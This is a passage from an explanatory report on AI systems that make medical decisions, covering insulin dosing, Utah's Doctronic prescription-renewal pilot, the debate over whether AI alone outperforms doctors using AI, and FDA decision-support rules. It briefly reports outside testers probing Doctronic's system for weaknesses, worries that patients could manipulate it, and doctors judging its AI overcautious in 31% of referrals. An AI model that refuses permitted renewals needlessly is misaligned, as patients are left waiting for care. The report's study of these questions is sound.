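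The clearance also lets the company make certain changes without applying again, provided they pass tests agreed in advance. The company may change the highest dose that a clinician can enter, the number of readings the software averages and how it defines symptoms such as those of low blood sugar, but not the method of calculation. Jia and colleagues wanted this kind of advance permission for sorting rules. Some of these settings are the limits that made the handover acceptable, so clinicians need to know about each change. The company has promised to tell them through the app, the clinicians' website and the instructions for use.

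A clinician has judged the plan that produces each dose, but nobody judges the individual dose. It would be fair to hold the clinician responsible for setting a target too low for a frail patient, and the company responsible for a miscalculation or a misheard number. The FDA did not settle who is responsible, and it states in its clearance letter that it does not evaluate contract liability warranties.

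### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that companies can test AI products. Doctronic, a New York start-up, began its pilot under this arrangement around the start of 2026. State and federal laws do not otherwise allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

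A patient confirms that he is in Utah and proves his identity. The software looks up his prescriptions in a national pharmacy database, asks about his health, and either renews the prescription or passes the request to a doctor. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

The list of about 190 permitted drugs includes treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as birth control. It leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, pharmacists can see which renewals came from AI and can refer any of them to a Doctronic doctor licensed in Utah.

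Human review shrinks over three phases. In phase 1, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes out. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in phase 2 and a random sample in phase 3. Accounts differ on when phase 1 should end. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts this after the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, whereas *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts it after the first 250 patients. Counting by drug class would require far more checking because there are so many drugs on the list.

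In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. Either the first or the second doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

The rise from 91% to 97% is less reassuring than it looks, because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had not approved. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the approved ones. Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

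At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and the second would share the first's doubts about roughly 22 of those. If doctors checked only 10% of cases, as in phase 2, nearly 60 of the 65 would reach a pharmacy before any doctor had looked at them.

The AI passed the other 28% of requests to doctors, who thought it was too cautious in 31% of those cases. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would save some patients a wait, but the agreement figures come from the cautious version, so a looser one would need its own period of full review.

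About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where its AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses, although the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

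### What a pharmacy record leaves out

Suppose the breathless man had a clot in his lung, and the hospital sent him home with apixaban, an anti-clotting drug on Doctronic's list. Some months later he asks for a renewal. The pharmacy database shows the apixaban but not the ibuprofen he buys off the shelf for his knee, and taking the two together makes serious bleeding more likely. It also can't show whether he still needs apixaban, which many patients can stop after a few months. Renewing a prescription unchanged still involves judging that the original decision remains right.

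Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, similarly says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to work out whether the drug caused it.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to a patient's full health record before a prescription could be renewed. It decided that Doctronic should recommend either sharing the record or having a free remote appointment, but should still serve patients who refuse both. The office said a strict requirement would limit patients' access, since an estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also pointed out that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew drugs with little information, and that busy clinics often approve renewals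 after only a brief look. It expected the pilot to produce useful data on safety and on what stops patients from sharing their records.

The comparison with existing practice is reasonable, and the office acknowledged its limits. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. A full record also helps most in long-term illness, which Doctronic deals with.

The office also argued that the list already excluded the drugs for which a record matters most, but the same memorandum proposed extra safeguards for several drugs still on it. Before renewing apixaban, the software would have to ask about bleeding, recent or planned procedures and newly started drugs such as aspirin or ibuprofen, and send anyone who answered yes to a doctor. A doctor would also see patients after about 90 days to check their kidney function and decide whether they still needed the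 drug. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need recent blood tests. The office wanted flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, taken off the list. These precautions would probably protect the breathless man, although if he had been taking ibuprofen for years, a question about new drugs might not reveal it.

### Objections and liability

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April 2026 it called for an immediate halt because of the risks to patients, but the state refused (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the law lets them waive rules temporarily and that they thoroughly vet each company's safety plan. The board and the state later set up a joint working group. John Whyte, head of the AMA, has warned that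 using AI without a doctor's input poses serious risks. Other critics worry that people with addictions could manipulate the system.

Doctronic's position on liability was contradictory. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the company had malpractice insurance holding the AI to the same standard of accountability as a doctor. Yet the memorandum quotes terms of service in which Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the fees would exceed $200 only if a patient renewed more than 50 prescriptions in six months.

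The policy office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. In its slides for the board, the State of Utah listed updated terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements. This correction was important because insurance does little for an injured patient if the company's terms prevent a claim. The state has separately agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*.

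By November 2026 the state had kept the pilot running but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

### What made a handover possible

Someone has to be able to check whether the software was right. Experts can grade the same retina in more detail, and the next day's glucose reading shows whether the insulin dose was enough. Prescription renewals are harder to check because the pilot compares the AI with doctors who sometimes disagree with each other, and the most important harms are rare and may take months to appear. Even if 250 patients renewed their drugs and none came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2% (roughly 3 ÷ 250, with 95% confidence).

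All three systems can take only a few actions, which is probably the main reason regulators were willing to consider them. But a short list of actions does not by itself limit the consequences. With UpDoc, a clinician chooses the maximum dose for each patient. Doctronic's "renew" is a single action, but it could mean another month of a mild allergy treatment or of a drug that can cause bleeding in the brain.

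Some mistakes are easier to undo than others, even within one system. An unnecessary eye referral uses up an appointment, and a missed case can often wait a year, although lost sight may not come back. Too little insulin is easy to correct at the next step, but too much can make a patient collapse within hours. UpDoc's rules reflect this by letting the dose fall daily but rise only every three to ten days. Wrongly approving or refusing a renewal can be serious. If the software wrongly refuses a patient, they may run out of apixaban while waiting for a doctor.

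The route back to a clinician therefore matters as much as the decision itself. An UpDoc patient always has a clinician, because one had to prescribe the app and write the plan. LumineticsCore refers patients to the specialists who would have examined them anyway, but a referral does not guarantee an appointment where specialists are scarce. Doctronic's fallback is a company doctor who may never have met the patient. That doctor could be the only clinician involved for people with no doctor of their own, who may gain most from easy renewals.

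Judged on these features, the eye and insulin systems are better candidates for a handover than a list of 190 drugs. Utah could choose more carefully, as a newer pilot there suggests. Since October 2026, Nolla Health's app has scanned patients' faces and chosen among eight acne creams and gels. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. The medical board met the company before the launch and chose the doctor who oversees the reviews. Nolla's software makes a bigger decision than Doctronic's, because it selects a new treatment instead of continuing an old one. But the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and patients can stop the treatment if they occur, so starting an acne gel may well be safer to leave to AI than renewing apixaban.

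## The claim that AI alone will do better than doctors using AI

The eye-screening, insulin and prescription systems each take over one limited question. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI will soon do most of a doctor's thinking better than the doctor, and that doctors who correct it will tend to make the result worse. They were responding in part to Robert Wachter, head of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who had predicted that the best care would come from doctors using AI and that care from AI alone would be medicine's "economy class".

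### From five tasks to a case against review

The essay divides medical thinking into five tasks: getting relevant information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Emanuel and colleagues reviewed studies published since January 2024 and claim that generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed doctors at all five. They expect the gap to widen, because the models are improving quickly while doctors who rely on them may lose skill.

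Emanuel and colleagues argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two combined. A doctor who reviews the AI's work to catch its errors would then lower its accuracy on average. They think autonomous AI will probably be ready for some clinical workflows, and maybe many, by 2030. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). They also accept that surgery and childbirth still need human hands.

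Two of the four have a commercial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online clinic that treats patients with AI, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, whose models supply some of the evidence. Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that Neal Khosla has described Curai's mission as proving that AI could outperform people at the core cognitive work of medicine. Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, came to this view after years of dismissing Vinod Khosla's forecast that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*.

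In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, Prasad responds to complaints about these interests by saying that most essays in the journal come from people who profit from what they recommend. Even if that is true, it is no reason to trust this selection of studies more.

### How well AI does by itself

Several studies have had AI work through cases without a doctor. In the table, only the doctors in the last row had access to the AI's recommendations.

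| AI system | Cases | Measure | AI | Doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMIE | 159 text chats with actors | Correct diagnosis ranked first | 78% | 66% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 377 complex written cases | Correct diagnosis ranked first | 60% | 15.9%, on 302 of the cases |
| MIRA | 311 past emergency cases, with software playing the patient | Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| OpenAI's o1 | Records of 76 emergency patients, at first assessment | Exact or very close diagnosis | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |
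| Cedars-Sinai's system | 461 real online urgent-care visits | Optimal treatment recommendation | 77.1% | 67.1% |

The AMIE figures come from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine* that lists a limitation beside each result. For AMIE, the limitation is that the doctors were not used to consulting by text. The doctors' 15.9% in the second row appears to come from a Google experiment in the same list, in which 20 internists worked on 302 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. When the doctors could each list ten diagnoses, their lists included the right one 44.4% of the time without AI and 51.7% with it, compared with 59.1% for Google's model alone. This matches the pattern Emanuel and colleagues describe, but these cases already contain the clues a doctor needs, and a new patient's story may not.

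Emanuel and colleagues' example for choosing tests is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which guides a language model through a case as the model asks questions and orders tests. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that the system could order up to $8,000 of tests for each of 56 difficult cases. It was right about four times as often as doctors, and its tests cost $2,396 per case, compared with $2,963 for theirs. But the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A fairer comparison would have let them look things up, as they would in a hospital.

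MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), a version of which Bao and colleagues compared with Decision2Care, carries out more of the decision. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes it working inside a sealed copy of an electronic health record, where it questions the patient, orders and interprets tests, and writes a treatment plan. Four experienced specialists scored 78.1% on the same 311 cases, and a mixed group of specialists and trainees scored 71.1%. Reviewers who did not know which recommendations came from MIRA found no dangerous drug interactions in MIRA's recommendations.

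The cases came from real hospital records, but a second AI played each patient, using text from the discharge summary. Doctors write that summary at the end of a hospital stay, when they know what was wrong and which details mattered. If the breathless man's doctors had found out about his ibuprofen, the simulated patient could mention it as soon as MIRA asked, but the man himself might not. MIRA's developers favour using it under a doctor's supervision, according to EMJ's *EHR-integrated AI agent boosts clinical decisions*.

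Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used the unedited records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced doctors each gave a second opinion at three points, based on the text available at each. At the first assessment, when the least information was available, o1 named the exact or a very close diagnosis for 51 patients, and the doctors did so for 42 and 38. At admission, the figures were 62 for o1 and 60 and 53 for the doctors. Two other doctors scored the answers and could rarely tell which came from the AI.

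This is good evidence that o1 can diagnose from a messy record. It is weaker evidence about emergency care, because nobody used these opinions to treat a patient and the two doctors could not see or hear the patients. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues also point out that emergency decisions are often more about whom to treat first and whom to admit than about getting the diagnosis exactly right.

Their study also included written cases. On five management cases, an early version of o1 had a median score of 89%, compared with 41% for doctors using GPT-4 and 42% for GPT-4 alone. Most of the gap between o1 and the doctors therefore reflects the difference between the two models. The study didn't test doctors using o1, so this result doesn't show that AI does better without doctors.

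### Real patients at Cedars-Sinai

The Cedars-Sinai study comes closest to testing the essay's conclusion. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler that relies heavily on the study. Patients at an online urgent-care service described their complaints to an AI in a structured chat, and the AI recommended treatment. A doctor with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and made the final decision. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal more often than the doctors'.

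Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* gives several reasons for caution. The patients had simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary, and in 21% of cases the AI's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation. The reviewers were not blinded, so their opinions of AI could have affected their ratings. The doctors had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have read them. If many didn't, the study compared AI with doctors working alone and shows little about what happens when a doctor corrects AI.

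Other results suggest that AI's lead depends on what researchers measure. In an interview with the radiologist Marc Succi, Medical Economics reports that language models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had complete information, but failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes a test of 31 models on 100 real requests for specialist advice. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases.

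The essay's evidence for the five tasks also comes largely from different systems: AMIE for taking histories, o3 for diagnosis, MAI-DxO for tests, and the voice-based system from the 32-patient trial for diabetes. MIRA combines most of these tasks, but only in simulation. Showing that the best system for each task outperforms doctors does not show that one system can manage a real patient's care from the first question to treatment, because an omission in the history can cause errors in all the later steps.

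### What experiments on people with AI have found

The main support for the claim about review is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis compared averages using Hedges' *g*, which gives the gap between two groups in standard deviations, so that results on different scales can be combined.

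Across all the experiments, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than AI alone when AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Emanuel and colleagues report the meta-analysis's finding correctly, and it is a reason to doubt that adding a doctor can only make AI safer. But in more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. In those three, people and AI together did slightly better on average than either alone (*g* = 0.22), but the 95% confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the task helps or harms. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence against having a person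 make the final decision after seeing the AI's input, but it provides very little evidence about dividing the work by step or by case.

Emanuel and colleagues also treat older studies inconsistently. According to epocrates, they set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But most of the AI in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments was even older and was not generative.

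A newer analysis by the same group removes much of that difficulty. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and pool experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 the analysis included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included AI working alone, so the second figure is based on a small part of the data. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work.

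In this newer set of experiments, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of this kind. Vaccaro and colleagues call the new finding exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. Still, it favours the separate roles proposed by Rajpurkar and Topol over both double-checking and AI alone.

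Emanuel and colleagues cite *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 52 studies in clinical settings. AI improved clinicians' performance, but a clinician using AI rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output at the same time, which is in tension with the common advice to withhold the output until the doctor has reached her own view. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues found 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and report that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently, so any pooled average combines rather different measures.

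The pattern has exceptions. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated written explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. An estimated 85.4% of the AI drafts that doctors had revised scored at least 4 for medical validity, compared with 64.6% of explanations by doctors alone and 53.3% of those by AI alone. This is relevant to practice because much of a doctor's work with patients is explaining things. The scenarios were invented and came from one hospital, but the result fits the 2024 meta-analysis, in which human-AI combinations did better at creating content than at choosing between fixed options.

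### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A doctor reviews them all and corrects 30 of the 100 errors, but also replaces 60 of the 900 right answers with wrong ones. The pair gets 900 + 30 − 60 = 870 cases right, which is 30 fewer than the AI alone.

To find when review helps, let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils. The pair's accuracy is

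*a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *s a*.

This is higher than *a* only if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *s a*, or equivalently if

*c*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

A doctor improves on the AI only if her chance of correcting a wrong answer, divided by her chance of spoiling a right one, is greater than the odds that the AI is correct. At 90% accuracy those odds are 9 to 1. The doctor in the example corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils about 6.7% of right ones, a ratio of only 4.5, so she lowers the AI's score. She would help an AI that was right 80% of the time, where the odds are 4 to 1, and raise its score from 800 to about 807 out of 1,000.

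As the AI improves, the doctor has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she could wrongly change. The table shows how careful she must be if she always corrects 30% of the errors.

| AI's accuracy | Errors she corrects per 1,000 cases | Share of right answers she may spoil before review does harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 60 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 30 | 3.3% |
| 95% | 15 | 1.6% |
| 99% | 3 | 0.3% |
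| 99.9% | 0.3 | 0.03% |

Emanuel made this point to Southwick using the last row, saying that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who changes its answer is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one. That would be true of almost any doctor who overrode AI freely, but not of one who did so only on the rare occasions when she had very good evidence.

An AI's accuracy alone does not determine whether human review helps. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they must have replaced at least four of its right answers with wrong ones for every 100 reviews. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors for every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect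 that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

That explanation is plausible, but a doctor can improve on AI without being more accurate overall. She needs useful information that the AI lacks, and she needs to use it well. Most of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study had such information but did not use it well.

A hospital could therefore try changing how doctors override the AI before it stops having them review the AI's answers. Suppose the doctor in the first example may overrule the AI only when she can name a fact it did not have, such as that the patient buys ibuprofen for himself. She might then correct 15 errors instead of 30 and change 5 right answers to wrong ones instead of 60, and the pair would get 910 cases right. These figures are invented, and the rule would fail if doctors learned to supply a reason for every hunch. Everett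 and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their trial in *From Tool to Teammate*, where they suggest that poor collaboration may be a key obstacle to useful AI in diagnosis.

To pass the break-even point, doctors must correct more of the AI's answers than they spoil, which is easy to check in practice. By independent doctors' ratings, the edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses did not do this. This result supports Emanuel and colleagues' claim more directly than any comparison of average scores.

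Counting cases treats every error as equally serious, though. In the first example, the doctor introduced two errors for each one she removed. If the errors she removed would have done, on average, more than twice as much harm as those she introduced, patients would be better off with her review even though it lowered accuracy. A doctor who catches 30 missed blood clots and orders 60 unnecessary chest X-rays has probably done well. This benefit doesn't show up in studies that report only the share of correct answers.

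### Distrust of algorithms and loss of skill

Emanuel and colleagues give two reasons to expect doctors to make poor decisions about when to override AI. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and overrule a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than people. According to Medical Economics, their essay says that about 75% of studies of algorithm aversion have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Algorithm aversion is one possible cause of automation neglect.

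In the formula, algorithm aversion raises *s*, the share of the AI's right answers that doctors change to wrong ones. With automation bias, a doctor who accepts every answer leaves the pair exactly as accurate as the AI alone, though her involvement adds a salary and a delay. The pair can be less accurate than the AI only if the doctor overrules right answers, so algorithm aversion matters more to the argument.

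An effect found in 75% of studies may still be small, and it can change with experience. For example, the radiologists followed by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues overruled their clot-finding software much less by its second year. If doctors come to trust good software with use, hour-long experiments will exaggerate how much doctors worsen its results. Doctors may equally stop checking the software's output, in which case *c* falls too.

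The other reason is deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for spotting these growths at the end of 2021. After that, whether a doctor had the software's help depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

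Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Whether AI caused the drop in detection is much less certain. The study was observational and had no comparison centres without the software. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in total, so the doctors may have been more rushed. When they used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the rate before the software arrived. Lost skill would not easily explain that figure, unless the software was little help. A change in the patients or the workload might explain the lower rates both with and without AI. The researchers did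 adjust for some differences between patients, and the results are worrying enough to justify repeating the study with a control group.

Even if using AI does erode doctors' skills, that does not clearly favour AI alone. Doctors who lose skill become worse at reviewing AI's work, which strengthens the argument against having them review it. But a hospital that hands the task over to AI completely will soon have nobody who can do it. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will still need skilled doctors when a power cut or a cyberattack takes the computers offline. To stay skilled, those doctors would have to keep practising, presumably on patients for whom AI would have done better.

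### Objections to the evidence

Several replies accept that better results for patients should settle the matter, but deny that anyone has shown such results. Topol commented that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies did not involve real-world medicine. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, he called the MIRA and AMIE results preliminary for similar reasons.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji notes that hospitals trying to improve care have long measured processes, such as whether a patient got the recommended drug, because processes are easier to count than recoveries. Some were closely linked to patients' health, but others spread widely on weak evidence. Ranji argues that studies of AI risk the same mistake when they score history-taking, test choices or guideline-following separately. His example is the Kenyan trial, in which AI improved the notes but did not clearly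 reduce treatment failure.

This is a strong objection to inferring "best medical care" from five tasks. The Kenyan trial supports it less firmly than Ranji suggests, because the result was compatible with a modest benefit. The trial also tested clinicians using AI, so it doesn't show how AI would perform alone. The objection applies to doctors too, since low scores on separate tasks do not prove that they give bad care, and a review that lowers a diagnosis score may or may not harm patients.

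Another dispute is whether AI can get the facts from patients. An Oxford study found that language models diagnosed much less well when members of the public described cases to them than when they received the written case. Wachter thinks this suggests that patients do not know which details matter. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the participants were describing someone else's symptoms, and that a real sufferer would not reduce "the worst headache" of their life to a bad headache, as one participant did. This criticism is fair, but their own counter-evidence includes AMIE's interviews, where the patients were also not describing their own symptoms but were actors with scripts. Specialists rated AMIE's handling of the patient's complaint favourably in 97% of cases and the doctors' in 50%.

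Emanuel and Baker-Butler also stress the failures of current care, citing estimates that doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year and that 15% to 35% of older people living at home take drugs that are unsuitable for them. Waiting for perfect evidence about AI would therefore leave patients exposed to these errors. But Emanuel admits that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients, and without that figure it is hard to say how good AI must be before it should work alone.

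### Objections to the goal

The American College of Physicians holds that AI should have only a supportive role and "should not replace physician decision-making". This is a position about who should decide, and the College does not name a level of accuracy at which it would change its mind. Better results for AI would therefore not by themselves refute that position.

The American Medical Association (AMA) makes both kinds of objection. In August 2026 it published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society. Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the framework describes human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology as doctors' lasting responsibilities. It also makes doctors responsible for balancing risks and making decisions that fit each patient's circumstances and goals. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens that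 performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. According to TecnoAndroid, he also objects that many of the studies are simulations, that some were not blinded and that not all support the claim.

Researchers could test part of the AMA's case by asking patients treated by AI and patients treated by doctors whether their treatment fits their own goals. AI with time for a long conversation might do well. But no trial can settle whether a patient is owed a decision by another person, even if that decision is slightly less accurate.

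Wachter, who is between the two camps, agrees that AI given a well-prepared set of facts will often outperform doctors, and that doctors may interfere. But he objects that a doctor does more than diagnose and choose treatment. He compares doctors to doormen, whom automatic doors should have made redundant but who still take in parcels, feed residents' pets and listen to their complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that, unlike keeping a doorman, keeping a doctor who overrides the AI's correct answers might kill someone.

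That reply is convincing only where the doctor's other work depends on her being able to overrule the AI. A doctor can break bad news or help a frightened patient choose between two reasonable treatments without changing the AI's diagnosis. Prasad goes further and suggests that a nurse with a good bedside manner could provide the human contact. AI would then decide some matters alone while people still looked after the patient, which is closer to a division of work than to care by AI alone.

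A trial could resolve the dispute about evidence by randomly assigning real patients to a doctor, to AI, or to a doctor using the same AI, and then following their health. None of the studies above did this. Emanuel told Southwick that unsettled rules on regulation, liability and payment are holding such trials back. A hospital could start with a narrow group, such as adults with urinary symptoms at an online clinic, and record every override along with what happened to the patient. These records would give the hospital *c* and *s* for its own doctors, and might show which of their corrections prevented harm.

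## What the law requires of the clinician who oversees AI

Whether a doctor's review improves on AI's decisions is still in dispute, but lawmakers in the United States and the European Union already rely on that review. US law leaves some software unregulated on the ground that a clinician can check its recommendations. EU law requires companies to build high-risk AI so that a person can oversee it. In both systems, most of the duties fall on the companies that make the software. (Negligence and product liability are a separate subject.)

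### Four conditions for staying outside device law

In the US, the FDA normally regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act made an exception for software that meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these legal conditions, but the guidance itself is not binding.

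| Condition | Software that meets it | Software that does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from measuring equipment | Uses a radiologist's written report | Reads the X-ray itself |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Uses test results and clinical guidelines | Draws on sources that nobody can verify |
| It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional | Ranks treatments for an irregular heartbeat | Advises the patient directly |
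| The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so need not rely primarily on it | Shows which guideline it applied and how the patient fits it | Does not reveal which facts it used |

Software must meet all four conditions to qualify for the exception. Programs that read mammograms, retinal photographs or biopsy slides are devices because they analyse images, and UpDoc is a device because it tells patients how much insulin to take. The exception therefore matters most for software that works from text and individual test results, including many programs that use language models.

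It can be hard to tell a measurement from a pattern. One blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is a pattern. Pulse readings from separate clinic visits generally count as medical information, whereas hourly readings from a hospital ward do not. For the two toddlers on the sepsis ward, the change in pulse since breakfast was more informative than the noon reading, but software that followed the change would be a device for that reason alone. That is not necessarily bad, since the FDA oversees devices, but it gives companies a reason to prefer the less informative design.

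### What a clinician must be able to review

For the independent-review condition, the FDA recommends that a company state who should use the software and for which patients. The company should also list the information the software needs and describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data went into it and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out any that are missing. Companies may take another approach if it lets the clinician review the basis of the software's recommendation.

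One of the agency's examples, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces, shows how demanding this can be. A program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the written report and the rest of the woman's record. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, and the doctor has enough time to consider its advice. It still counts as a device because the company does not say which parts of the record the program uses, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which facts most influenced a particular suggestion.

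The condition applies to what the company provides and does not oblige the doctor to read any of it. The FDA does not normally review software outside the definition of a device before doctors use it, so the doctor may be the main protection against a wrong recommendation. Relying on the doctor in this way is reasonable only if doctors who can see the basis of a recommendation usually notice when it is wrong.

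### What changed from the 2022 guidance

The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software drew criticism, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. FDA officials stressed at a March briefing that the four statutory conditions had not changed (transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, calls the updates to the guidance incremental.

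The most important change is that the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single answer, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency still holds that a specific diagnosis or instruction is not a "recommendation", so software that gives one is still a device. Its examples of software covered by the change include a program that recommends a particular antibiotic, and one that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. The guidance gives no general method for deciding when only one option is appropriate, and doctors may disagree about that.

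The FDA also changed how it treats software for time-critical decisions. In 2022 it held that such software directed the doctor's judgement instead of supporting it. Now it asks whether the doctor has enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. According to the National Law Review, some of the old wording remained in the new guidance, perhaps by oversight. The agency deleted a leftover reference when it reissued the document on 29 January.

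The new reasoning changes little in practice for sepsis, because software that detects it and raises an alarm is still a device. Other hospital software now has more room to fall outside that definition. Officials said in March that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device, and that predicting harm within 24 hours does not always do so either.

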